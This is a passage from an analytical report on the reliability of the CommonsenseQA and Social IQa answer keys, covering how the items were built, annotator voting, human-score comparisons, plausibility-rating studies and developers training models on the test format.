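None of these studies used CommonsenseQA or Social IQa, and the size of their effects may differ on those benchmarks. Most exam questions have one answer that a marker can check, but on everyday questions, a lower score in the open-ended format may reflect the marker's strictness as much as any weakness in the model.

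### Training for the format

Training a model on a benchmark's own training items is legitimate. Sap and colleagues offered Social IQa as training material as well as a test, and they reported that BERT-large did better on COPA and the Winograd schemas after training on Social IQa. Such training can also raise Social IQa scores considerably. UNICORN, a model with 11 billion parameters, trained on six commonsense collections including Social IQa and scored 83.2% on it. Gopher, which is about 25 times larger, scored 50.2% without such training.

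UNICORN's advantage may come partly from knowledge of social life and partly from familiarity with how Social IQa's annotators write. When Li and colleagues put 64 solved examples before each question, Gopher's Social IQa score rose from 50.2% to 57.5%, while its HellaSwag and PIQA scores rose by a point or less. Sixty-four examples can't teach a model much about people, but they can show it what a Social IQa answer looks like. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the benchmark's unnatural phrasing.

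Developers can also prepare a model for a test by training it on questions of the same kind, without using any of the test's own items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in their 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from *contamination*, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. A search for copied test items would not detect it.

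There is good evidence that developers do this. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the stage between general training and final tuning, reports that question-and-answer data is increasingly common there. In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026), 100,000 of the 568,000 examples used at this stage are multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training collection. The purpose is especially clear in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers saw that scores based on the probability of the answer text leveled off much earlier in training than scores based on choosing a letter. They concluded that the format was the main obstacle and had another model write four multiple-choice questions for each of a set of documents. Because the documents were already in the training data, the questions taught the format without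 adding facts.

Developers can also select ordinary text because it resembles a benchmark. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a model trained on text selected to match ten tests needed only 55% of the computing power to equal one trained on text from a strong existing selection method. Text chosen to resemble HellaSwag alone produced the best HellaSwag score, 61.5%, but only 28.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing. Text chosen to resemble ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gave 48.1% on MMLU.

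Developers still use CommonsenseQA to help choose training data. *WRAP++* (2026) uses it as one of 12 tests to compare training mixtures on a seven-billion-parameter model. The standard mixture scored 74.2% and the new one 73.0%. That difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who repeatedly keeps whichever mixture scores higher will gradually favor data that suits the test.

Developers may add such data for reasons other than raising their scores. People ask chatbots questions, so training a model to answer them is useful in its own right. Some developers also try to make the effect visible. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the last training stage, run from the same starting point, one with 7% instruction data and one without. The developers released a model from each version so that others could take the difference into account.

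Whether training for the multiple-choice format does any harm depends on whether the gains extend to other formats. Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on additional multiple-choice questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, while its accuracy on the open versions stayed at 26.6%. When they trained it on all four formats instead, open accuracy rose to 34.2% and multiple-choice accuracy to 52.7%. The four-format set was about twice as large, but a mixed set the same size as the multiple-choice set also raised open accuracy, to about 31%. They made only small changes to models that had already finished their main training, so the results don't show that multiple-choice data is useless at every stage. They do show that a developer can raise a model's multiple-choice score by more than five points without making the model better at answering the same kind of question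 in its own words.

### Is a shortcut a problem if the model doesn't use it?

Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it also has the question. "Mop up" may both stand out from the other two options and follow from the story about Alex. If a model picks it, the score doesn't show which of these led to the choice. For the same reason, subtracting 45.5% from 66.0% doesn't tell us how often BERT-large used the story. The options-only result shows only how far the items can be solved without the story or question.

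To find out whether a model is using a shortcut, researchers need items where the shortcut and the question lead to different options. CommonsenseQA partly meets this need. Its three river questions all include waterfall, bridge and valley as options, and each has a different one as its gold label, so a model that always prefers "waterfall" gets only one right. Researchers can also have the model reason about the question before it sees any options. According to Piercy and colleagues' summary of Raman and colleagues' results, models scored higher on multiple-choice than on free-text questions when they reasoned with the options in view, but not when they reasoned first.

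Another defense is that choosing is itself a useful skill. A robot in Alex's kitchen would have to choose among the actions it can perform.

But choosing well in practice includes noticing when every option is bad. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the correct answers to some questions about long passages and told the models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still gave an answer to at least 87% of these questions. When "none of these" was listed as an option, all the models did better, but most also rejected more questions that did have an answer.

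### Can the format be repaired?

Eltahir and colleagues removed those answers as part of a redesign called *answer pooling*. They take several questions about the same passage, combine all their options into one list, and have the model assign an option to each question, using each option at most once. With five questions of four options each, the chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about one in a thousand to one in two million. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it in the longer list, but one that relied on rejecting three weak options now faces distractors that are plausible answers to neighboring questions.

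The drop in accuracy, which the researchers call the *elimination credit*, varied widely between models. On the passage questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while gpt-oss-20b fell from 71.2% to 47.4%. Because a longer list might be harder to handle, they also tried lists of the same length in which every distractor was a correct answer from an unrelated group. With these lists, every text model's accuracy on the passage questions returned to the multiple-choice level or higher. The plausible distractors had caused the drop, and the weaker models had relied more on eliminating them.

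Lee and Son's lists of 100 Korean sentences work on the same principle. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in their test, fell from 98.8% with four options to 85.7% with 100 on the harder lists. Their tests with padding text suggest that the difficulty came more from ranking so many similar candidates than from reading a long prompt.

Both designs need distractors that are definitely wrong, which are often unavailable for everyday questions. Pooling can cause problems even for Talmor and colleagues' river questions, which share a topic and three of their options. In the combined list of nine options, "bank", a distractor from another of the questions, would be a second good answer, besides "bridge", to the question about watching the water fall and staying dry. Eltahir and colleagues look for such clashes by having three models search the list for a second correct answer. On commonsense questions,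 that search depends on the same judgment about what counts as a good answer that the annotators had to make when writing the original items.

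## How did each question get one correct answer?

The annotators who wrote CommonsenseQA received an answer and wrote a question to fit it. In Social IQa, a worker wrote right and wrong answers to the same question, and other workers then voted on them.

### From a concept to a question

The gold labels in CommonsenseQA come from ConceptNet, a *knowledge graph*, which is a network of words and short phrases joined by labeled links. For example, a link labeled UsedFor joins "car" to "driving". ConceptNet's sources include the online dictionary Wiktionary, games designed to collect everyday facts, and the public project Open Mind Common Sense (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016, *ConceptNet 5.5*). By 2016 it had over 21 million links.

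Talmor and colleagues removed links with vague labels, such as RelatedTo, and concepts longer than four words. They put the remaining links into groups of three that shared a topic and a label, which gave each group three possible answers. In one group, the label AtLocation connected "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

A worker saw these four words, without the label, and wrote three questions that mentioned a river. Each question had to fit one of the three answers and rule out the other two. Workers had to avoid words closely related to the answer, such as "open" for "door", because they would give it away. The worker then added two distractors to each question. For the question about the upright cup, the worker took "pebble" from ConceptNet's other river concepts and came up with "mountain" independently.

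No one had to consider what besides a waterfall could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. Water also falls from a weir or a dam, but neither was among the worker's three concepts, so neither could be the answer.

The procedure also left a clue in each question, because four of the five options come from ConceptNet and a worker wrote the fifth. A note on the *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* explains that a program that can consult ConceptNet may be able to discard the worker's option and choose from the other four. The team stopped accepting results from such programs, according to the benchmark's home page, *Question Answering Challenge Targeting Commonsense Knowledge* (Talmor, 2021).

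### What two verifiers let through

Two workers from a separate group then checked each question. Each verifier chose an answer or marked the question unanswerable. Talmor and colleagues kept the question if at least one of the two chose the intended answer. The verifiers could not change a question's gold label.

Suppose that a share p of all people would choose the intended answer. Both verifiers miss it with probability (1 − p)², so:

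chance that the question survives = 1 − (1 − p)²

If half of all people would choose the intended answer, the question passes verification 75% of the time. In two out of three of those cases, only one of the two verifiers chose the intended answer. If only 30% of people would choose it, the question still passes about half the time. Even if both verifiers picked at random from five options, 36% of questions would pass.

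The check removed 15% of the questions. If all the questions had been equally clear, a verifier would have chosen the intended answer only about 61% of the time, since 0.39² is about 0.15. People did much better than that on the finished items, so the questions must have varied a lot in clarity. The check would have removed most questions that nearly everyone missed, but few of those on which people disagreed.

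Writers could stay on the job if at least 75% of their questions passed. A writer whose every question split people evenly would, on average, just meet that standard. Workers wrote 16,242 questions and 12,247 remained, a loss of about 25%, though verification removed only 15%. The team may also have thrown out the questions of writers who fell short of the standard, but the paper gives no breakdown.

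Of the 122 people who wrote questions, 10 wrote more than 85% of the collection. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) knew who had written 11,096 of the items and found that the five most productive writers had written about 70% of them. A small version of BERT could recognize these five from their items, scoring 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

Geva and colleagues also tested the model on items by each of these five writers after training it without that writer's items. When they moved a small share of those items into the training set, accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 percentage points for every writer, so the earlier scores had been low partly because the model had not seen that writer's work. The benchmark's official split is random, so the same few people wrote most of both the training and the test items. A model can therefore score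 higher by learning their habits, and the answer key largely reflects the answers that about ten people had in mind.

### Answers that only the writer would expect

One CommonsenseQA question asks where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop. The gold label is "iowa", and "town" is a distractor, although most people who buy pork chops at a corner shop are in a town and very few are in Iowa. The gold label makes more sense given the question writer's task, since "iowa" was presumably one of the three concepts in the group and the writer had to come up with a question for it.

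Another question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The gold label is "child's room" and one distractor is "own home". "Own home" is more likely to be true, since a toy in the child's room is also in the home. The gold label is still defensible because people usually want the most precise answer the question supports. "Iowa" can't be defended this way, since nothing in the pork chop question points to a particular state.

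Talmor and colleagues gave both items as examples of "bad granularity", their name for questions whose gold label is more specific than one of the distractors. They found it in 31% of the 100 items they examined. They discussed it as a difficulty for BERT-large and did not consider whether the answer key was at fault.

Talmor gives a different sort of example on the benchmark's home page, a question about why people read gossip magazines. The gold label is "entertained", and the distractors include "get information" and "learn". Many readers would probably give entertainment as the main reason, but someone who buys a magazine to find out which actors are divorcing is also getting information. The question's writer only had to believe that "entertained" was the best of the three concepts provided.

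### Two correct answers, one kept

Social IQa also started from a graph, *ATOMIC*, but this one allowed many answers to the same question. To build it, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected about 24,000 short descriptions of events and asked workers what probably happened before and after each one, and how people would feel. Up to three workers answered each question, giving up to four answers each. Someone who drinks coffee, for instance, may have needed to brew it or to buy it, and the graph can hold both answers. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues described these answers as "a distribution over *likely* inferences" and contrasted them with tasks where experts accept only one label. Other workers judged about 86% of the answers valid.

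The benchmark's events and question types came from ATOMIC, but workers wrote new answers. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) describe the steps in *SocialIQA*, the first version of their paper. One worker turned "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" into a sentence about Alex. Another expanded the sentence into a short story, adjusted the question, and wrote two correct answers and two incorrect ones.

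The question of what Alex will want to do next had two correct answers, "mop up" and "give up and order take out". Social IQa kept one correct answer per question, chosen at random, and in this case kept "mop up". A model's answer of "order a pizza" would therefore not match the answer key, even though an annotator had written almost the same thing as a correct answer.

Two more candidates for distractors came from a method called *question-switching*. Workers read the same story with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do before this, and wrote correct answers to that question. They suggested "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". This was meant to hide differences in style, because people who deliberately write wrong answers tend to use more negative words. In the first version of the benchmark, the handwritten wrong answers were 0.43 standard deviations more negative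 than the correct ones. For the switched answers, the difference was only 0.05.

From the four wrong answers, the researchers kept the two least *entailed* by the correct answer, meaning least likely to follow from it. This is a sensible way to avoid distractors that reword the correct answer, but it does not rule out a distractor that is right for another reason. For example, "give up and order take out" doesn't follow from "mop up", so the same check could let it through as a wrong answer.

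Question-switching adds to this risk because a true statement about the story may answer both questions. *Dataset Card for "social_i_qa"*, on the public dataset site Hugging Face, includes a story about Sydney, who passes a homeless woman asking for change, has none to give and feels bad afterwards. The question is how you would describe Sydney. The gold label is "sympathetic", and one distractor is "like a person who was unable to help". That distractor reads like an answer to how Sydney felt, but it also describes Sydney accurately.

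### Deciding by vote

Three workers then answered each finished item, and the option most of them chose became the gold label. In the first version, Sap and colleagues discarded the roughly 2% of items on which all three chose different options. For the final version, five more workers answered each development and test item, and the researchers again discarded items without a majority.

This rule removes an item only if its votes spread over all three options. An item that divides people between two options always survives, because three votes give a majority of at least 2 to 1 and five votes give at least 3 to 2. If half of all people favor each of those two options, chance decides the gold label.

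The published agreement figures also show roughly how many votes went against the majority. Workers in the first version had 90% agreement with the majority label. If that figure is the share of individual votes that matched the majority, it implies that about 70% of items had three matching votes and 30% had a 2–1 split:

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.90

The kappa of 0.70 points to the same proportions. All three pairs of workers agree on a unanimous item, but only one pair agrees on a 2–1 item. With those proportions, raw pairwise agreement would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 with three options. If so, about 13,000 of the first version's 44,811 items had a dissenting vote. Some of those votes must have been mistakes, and others may have come from workers who read the story differently, but the stored label looks the same in either case.

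The development and test sets shrank from 10,940 items to 4,178 between the two versions, while the training set lost only a few hundred. Besides the extra vote, Sap and colleagues applied *adversarial filtering*, which uses a program to remove items that are easy for a model. An item can be hard for a model because it takes some thought or because its gold label is doubtful. The five-person vote would have removed some doubtful items, but it could not detect an even split between two options.

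### The original human scores

The human score of 88.9% on CommonsenseQA comes from a vote of five new workers on each of 100 questions, so it doesn't show how well a typical person does. Suppose each worker is right 75% of the time. The chance that at least three of the five are right is:

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

Five people who each score 75% could therefore score about 90% as a group, assuming that all questions are equally hard, their errors are independent, and the right answer needs three votes to win. With five options, two votes can sometimes win, which would raise the group's score slightly.

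Real errors are not independent, as the first version of the benchmark shows. On its three-option items, Talmor and colleagues reported that individual answers were correct 89% of the time and majority answers 95% of the time. If the workers' errors had been independent, the majority would have been correct about 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the errors clustered on certain questions where most people did not choose the gold label, so adding more voters wouldn't help on those questions.

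The final paper gives only the majority-vote score, 88.9%. If errors clustered there too, a typical person's score was probably between 75% and 89%. The 88.9% is slightly puzzling, since a vote on 100 questions should give a whole-number percentage. With so few questions, the margin of error is about six points either way.

Talmor and colleagues used a vote because the workers were untrained and some might answer in bad faith. A vote reduces the effect of careless answers but hides honest disagreement. It also makes the comparison with models uneven, because BERT-large answered each question once while the human score combined five people's answers.

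For Social IQa, three new workers answered each of 900 development items and 900 test items. The human scores were 86.9% on the development items and 84.4% on the test items, but Sap and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three answers. If 84.4% is an average over individual answers, a typical worker matched the answer key about 84% of the time. If it is the score of a three-person majority, independent workers would each have needed to be right only 75% of the time (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 84.4%). A model that scores 80% would therefore be below a typical person if the human score is an average, but above one if it is a majority score.

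The first version of the paper reported a human score of 100%. Sap and colleagues explained that the majority vote was correct "by design", because the same vote had produced the answer key. The new score avoids this circularity by using new workers, and it measures how well they agree with the choices of an earlier group of online workers. The two groups still disagreed on a noticeable share of test items that had been through two rounds of voting.

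### What the released data leave out

By the time an item reached the public, it had lost most of the evidence about how people might answer it.

| Step | Lost from CommonsenseQA | Lost from Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | Good answers outside the three ConceptNet concepts | Good answers beyond the worker's two |
| Choosing the gold label | Nothing more | One of the two correct answers, at random |
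| Checking the item | Questions that both verifiers missed (15%) | Items without a majority (about 2% in the first version) |
| Releasing the data | Verifiers' choices | Individual votes |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* lists five fields for each item: an identifier, the question, its ConceptNet topic, the options and the gold label. The Social IQa card lists the story, the question, three answers and one label. Neither public copy has a field for individual votes or the writer's identity. Geva and colleagues thank Talmor for providing the annotation information they used, which suggests it was not in the public download.

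A researcher who has only these files can't tell whether a gold label was unanimous or won by a single vote. To find out, someone has to ask new people about the items, as Palta and colleagues did with 250 items from the two benchmarks. For more than 20% of these items, the option people rated most plausible was not the gold label.

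## Do people agree with the answer key when asked again?

Palta and colleagues asked their new annotators about the 125 items from each benchmark in two ways. In one task, people saw the whole item and chose the best answer. In the other, they saw the question with a single answer and gave that answer a *plausibility rating* from 1 to 5, where 1 means impossible, 2 technically possible, 3 plausible, 4 likely and 5 very likely. Someone rating "mop up" wouldn't see the other two options.

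Five people rated each answer. The 250 items have 1,000 answers between them, so the study collected 5,000 ratings.

Majority votes matched the answer key more often than average ratings did. In each benchmark, the answer with the highest average rating differed from the gold label on 28 of the 125 items (22.4%). These are the *disputed items*. When people voted on the same items, the majority chose the gold label on 89.1% of Social IQa items and 87.4% of CommonsenseQA items, so the vote differed from the key on only about 14 and 16 items, respectively. Even if all of those were disputed items, each benchmark has at least a dozen more for which the majority chose the gold label but another answer had a higher average rating.

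### How votes and ratings can differ

People may judge an answer differently when they can see the alternatives. In the CommonsenseQA question about the well-used toy car, "own home" should score at least as high as "child's room" when people rate each answer separately, but many people would choose "child's room" if they had to pick one, because it is more precise.

A vote also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose three people rate the gold label 4 and a distractor 3, while two people rate the gold label 2 and the distractor 5. The gold label wins the vote by three to two, but its average rating is lower than the distractor's (3.2 versus 3.8).

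Whether the vote or the ratings are the better check depends on what the answer key is for. In the vote, people do the same task as the model, so a high match shows that most people given the same list would choose the gold label. The ratings test the stronger assumption that the gold label is the most plausible answer and the distractors are clearly less plausible. This assumption is stronger because a distractor can lose the vote and still be a good answer.

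People agreed less in their ratings than in their votes. On Social IQa, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for ratings and 0.66 for votes. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.64 for ratings and 0.71 for votes. Some of this difference comes from the rating scale, since two people who both prefer "mop up" cast the same vote, but one may rate it likely and the other very likely. A low alpha for ratings therefore means that an average of five ratings is imprecise, especially on Social IQa, but it doesn't show that people disagree about which answer is best.

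The ratings still help predict the votes. People were more likely to agree on an answer when the options' plausibility ratings were far apart than when they were close, which would not have happened if the ratings were random.

### Was Ash proud or accomplished?

In one Social IQa item, Ash has retaken a test, and the question is how Ash feels. The benchmark counts "accomplished" as correct, but that answer had the lowest average rating of the three, at 3.6. "Relieved" averaged 4.2 and "proud" averaged 4.8.

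With only five ratings per answer, a different five people could have produced quite different averages. The *standard error* estimates how far an average would typically move from one sample of people to another:

standard error = standard deviation of the ratings / √(number of ratings)

Five whole-number ratings can average 4.8 only if four people gave a 5 and one gave a 4. Their standard deviation is 0.45, so the standard error for "proud" is 0.45 / √5 = 0.20. People disagreed much more about "accomplished". Its ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 and a standard error of about 0.68. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is:

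√(0.20² + 0.68²) ≈ 0.71

The gap is 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least two standard errors before they treat a difference as more than chance, and somewhat more when the sample is this small. If people in general rated the two answers equally, samples of five would still produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

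Palta and colleagues also chose this item as an illustration. Items picked because their ratings contradict the answer key often show a smaller gap when new people rate them. The ratings for Ash are therefore weak evidence that "proud" is a better answer than "accomplished". They are better evidence that "proud" is a good answer, since all five people rated it likely or very likely, yet a model that chooses it gets no credit.

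### How much of the 22.4% could be chance?

The same uncertainty affects every item. Suppose that ratings of each answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, roughly midway between the two values for Ash. The gap between two averages of five ratings then has a standard error of about 0.63. Even if people in general prefer the gold label, its closest rival will sometimes come out ahead:

| True lead of the gold label | Chance that the rival has the higher average |
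|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 21% |
| 1 point | 6% |
| 2 points | 0.1% |

The number of disputed items that chance would create depends on how many items have a distractor nearly as plausible as the gold label. In an invented set of 125 items, nobody, on reflection, prefers a different answer to the one in the key. A distractor is exactly as plausible as the gold label on 30 items, the gold label leads by half a point on another 30, and it leads by two points or more on the remaining 65. With five ratings per answer, chance would produce about 15 disputed items in the first group, six in the second and almost none in the third. The total of about 21 is three quarters of the number Palta and colleagues found.

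Most items are probably not that close. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, a 2025 follow-up by Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, the original ratings for 50 of the Social IQa questions average about 4.1 for the gold label and 2.3 for a randomly chosen distractor. On the 50 CommonsenseQA questions, the averages are about 4.4 and 2.4. Sampling error would rarely reverse a lead of almost two points. But Social IQa items have two distractors and CommonsenseQA items have four, and a single strong distractor is enough to make an item close.

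Chance could therefore account for a large part of the 22.4%, though the averages alone can't show how much. Chance can also hide disagreement with the key, since on some of the 97 undisputed items people in general may prefer a distractor that its five raters happened to rate low.

Even if the disputed items were due to chance, the answer key would still be partly in doubt. When a single distractor is exactly as plausible as the gold label, it comes out ahead by chance half the time. To produce all 28 disputed items this way, a benchmark would need about 56 such ties among its 125 items. The gold labels on those items would not be wrong, but the distractors would be equally good answers.

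The choice of items also adds uncertainty. With 28 disputed items out of 125, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the disputed share of a whole benchmark could plausibly be from 15% to 30%. The identical figures for Social IQa and CommonsenseQA are a coincidence of two small samples and don't show that the benchmarks are equally reliable.

### Sliders instead of choices

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) also asked new people to answer existing benchmark items, but covered more benchmarks in less depth. They drew 30 items from each of nine tests, including Social IQa and tests of irony, dark humor and moral judgment. The 117 participants, recruited on the online platform Prolific, completed 2,685 trials.

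On Social IQa, participants rated each option on a slider from "definitely disagree" to "definitely agree" instead of choosing one answer, then rated their confidence in that judgment on a second slider. Ying and colleagues counted a trial as a match if the participant rated the gold label highest of the three options. Participants matched the Social IQa labels 68% of the time. Across the nine tests, they averaged 69.7%, ranging from 45% on a test of whether online comments are supportive to 88% on a set of simple ethical questions.

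The overall average is hard to interpret because the tests have between two and four possible answers. People did better than chance even on the test with the lowest score, 45%, though they disagreed with most of its labels. Ying and colleagues describe that score as below chance, which they put at 50%. But the test has three labels, and they divided its slider into three almost equal parts, so a randomly placed slider would match the label about a third of the time.

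In one Social IQa item, Jan comes over one night and searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there. The question is why Jan did this, and the options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" (the gold label) and "secure". Most participants rated all three as highly likely on the sliders. Jan could be afraid of criminals and search the house to be safe, so agreeing with one answer gives no reason to reject the other.

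The scoring rule still counts only each participant's highest-rated answer. A participant who rates "be safe" at 96 and "was afraid of criminals" at 94 counts as disagreeing with the answer key, just like one who rates them at 96 and 4. The 68% therefore includes near-ties as well as firm disagreement.

The confidence ratings help distinguish doubt from moderate opinions. On many items across the nine tests, participants placed the first slider somewhere in the middle and reported high confidence. A forced choice can't record that someone is quite sure an answer is only fairly likely.

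The Social IQa figure comes from 180 trials, or about six per item. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. It is probably larger, because people responding to the same item see the same wording and the same close alternatives. At the extreme, if everyone gave the same answer to each item, there would be only 30 independent results and the margin would be about 17 points.

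### Three human scores for one benchmark

Researchers have published human scores of 68%, 84% and 89% for Social IQa. Each study measured something different, so the scores don't show that people got better or worse at the test.

| Study | Items | What people did | What counts as the human answer | Match with the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, 2019 | 900 | chose one option | not explained | 84.4% |
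| Palta and colleagues, votes, 2024 | 125 | chose one option | majority choice | 89.1% |
| Palta and colleagues, ratings, 2024 | 125 | rated one answer at a time | highest average rating | 77.6% |
| Ying and colleagues, 2025 | 30 | moved a slider for each option | each person's highest slider | 68% |

Much of the gap between the lowest and highest scores could arise because one study scored individuals and another scored majority votes. If five people each matched the gold label 68% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would match it about 81% of the time. That figure would be somewhat lower if their errors clustered on the same items.

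The tasks also differ. A forced choice counts a slight preference as a full vote, and people who find two answers equally good may look for the one the question's author had in mind. Sliders give them no reason to do so. The selection of items alone could also explain much of the gap between 84.4% and 89.1%, because the margin of error is two or three points for Sap and colleagues' 900 items and five or six for a sample of 125.

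Researchers can also show models the options separately or together. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) tried both on Social IQa. Showing the options together raised scores by up to 24%, and some strong models that had seemed about 30% worse than people came close to the human score. The usual human score comes from people who saw all the options together, so it isn't a fair comparison for a model given them separately.

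People showed a similar difference across Palta and colleagues' two tasks. On the same 125 Social IQa items, the human answer matched the gold label 77.6% of the time when people rated answers separately and 89.1% when they chose from the list. Because rating and choosing are different tasks, the 11.5-point difference can't isolate the effect of seeing the options, but it shows how much a human score can change while the items and answer key stay the same.

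Some newer benchmarks specify which kind of human score they report. *SocialReasonBench* (2026), a set of 532 questions about social situations in videos, gives each question to one person and describes the result as an individual-level estimate. Such an estimate is a suitable comparison for a model that answers each question once.

### How models did on the disputed items

The models that Palta and colleagues tested in 2024 scored much lower on the disputed items. On Social IQa, average accuracy was 53.8% on the 28 disputed items and 84.1% on the other 97. These models are now old, but the gap is still useful evidence about the items.

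If the disputed items had been a random selection, the models should have scored about equally well on both groups. A 30-point gap would then be unlikely, since even for a single model with those two scores it would be about three standard errors. So the ratings did pick out items that were different, even though there were few raters.

The result doesn't show that people in general preferred another answer on those items, because a model's accuracy can fall either when the gold label is wrong or when two options are about equally good. A model that narrowed each item to two equally good options and then guessed between them would score 50%, close to the 53.8% that the models averaged.

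A model that always chose the answer with the highest human rating would have scored 77.6% on the Social IQa items, getting every disputed item wrong and all the others right. Yi 34B scored 87.0%, so it must have chosen the gold label on some items where the human raters found another answer more plausible. It may have compared the options as the human voters did, or picked up on clues in the wording.

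### Has anyone repeated the study?

No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with the same 250 items and more raters. The 2025 follow-up by Palta and colleagues comes closest, but it had a different aim. They took 50 questions from each benchmark and kept the gold label and one random distractor for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. New annotators then rated the answers alongside one or both arguments, giving 3,000 ratings in total.

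One question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold label is "bedroom". The argument against it is that many people share a bedroom. This makes the reader think of a situation in which the answer would be wrong, though it adds no facts about the person in the question.

Arguments against the gold labels lowered their average rating by 1.4 points on Social IQa and 1.1 on CommonsenseQA. Arguments for a distractor raised its rating by almost half a point on both. Together, these effects reversed the usual order on Social IQa, where gold labels averaged 2.72 with an argument against them and distractors averaged 2.81 with an argument in their favor.

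A plausibility rating therefore depends partly on which circumstances come to mind. A rater who thinks of a shared bedroom may give a lower rating than one who doesn't, even though both understand the question. With five raters per answer, one or two such thoughts can change which answer is rated highest.

In the same study, arguments in favor of the gold label unexpectedly lowered its average rating, by 0.26 points on Social IQa and 0.44 on CommonsenseQA. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may take this to mean that it is only plausible. But the researchers reused the 2024 study's ratings for the answers without arguments instead of collecting new ones, so some of the drop could reflect a different group of raters. A difference in raters matters less for the arguments against the gold labels, where the changes were several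 times larger.

In the follow-up, 17 models, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, also rated the answers. These models were newer than most of those in the 2024 study, but because they rated answers instead of choosing between them, their results can't show whether the gap between disputed and undisputed items has narrowed.

In a larger check of Social IQa, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, had people examine the items for faults such as duplicates, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. The filtered version that Gevers and Daelemans used has about 1,300 of the original set's roughly 2,000 items, so the filter removed about a third, compared with the 22.4% that Palta and colleagues' ratings would flag. The two figures measure different things, because an item can be badly worded even when everyone gives the gold label the highest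 rating.

In *The Plausibility Machine Commonsense (PMC) Dataset*, Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) describe a large crowdsourced collection of plausibility judgments, though the statements judged come from another commonsense test. They argue that several people should rate each statement on a scale, because plausibility is subjective.

Repeating the 2024 study would require many more ratings to settle the close items. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a half-point gap between two answers' average ratings equals two standard errors when each answer has about 32 ratings. The 1,000 answers in the sample would therefore need 32,000 ratings. Palta and colleagues paid about $1,000 for the 3,000 ratings in their follow-up, so at the same rate the larger study would cost around $11,000.

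## Is the disagreement error, unclear wording or real difference?

More ratings would show how often people reject the answer key, but not why. Two people may answer the same item differently because one made a mistake, the item is badly written, the story leaves the answer open, or they have different experience or norms.

A clear example of an annotation error comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which annotators decide whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators write a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. In one item, the first statement is that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The second is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators marked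 a contradiction, but one also marked that the second statement follows, explaining that "the speaker does not understand". That explanation has nothing to do with Jesuits, and the same annotator rejected it when they saw it again at least a month later.

Badly written items are easy to find in Social IQa. In one, Skylar isn't certain the stove is off and goes back to check. The question is what Skylar needs to do before this, and the options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster". The first two aren't things a person can do, and the third names the wrong appliance. Palta and colleagues gave models this item as a worked example, with "anxious" as the answer.

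Another Social IQa item is worded clearly enough but leaves out a fact needed to answer it. Robin sees what a mess Aubrey is and changes her into clean clothes. Whether Robin is "a kind caretaker" or "a reliable friend" depends on whether Aubrey is a toddler, a patient or a friend who has had too much to drink.

People can also agree on all the facts and still answer differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of two annotators who each judge twice whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no. Both understand the remark, but they have different standards for what counts as offensive.

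### Faults in the items

Palta and colleagues looked for faults in all 28 disputed items from each benchmark and in an equal number of undisputed ones. They used five categories, and an item could belong to more than one. These are some of their CommonsenseQA examples:

| Category | Question | What the researchers noted |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | What might you do plenty of when you watch a film with friends? | "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" are all acceptable |
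| Mismatch between question and answers | In what regions of a town would you have found a dime store? | "old movie" and "past" are not regions of a town |
| Incoherent question | The flower grew tall to compete for sunlight. What did its neighbor do? | the question doesn't say who the neighbor is |
| No good answer | What would a person need to do if the captain dies at sea? | none of the options is suitable |
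| No prominent issue | What are people likely to do when an unexpected decent outcome occurs? | none |

Ambiguity and mismatch were the most common faults in the disputed items, while most undisputed items had no prominent issue. The ratings therefore identified items with real defects, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the disputes as a whole.

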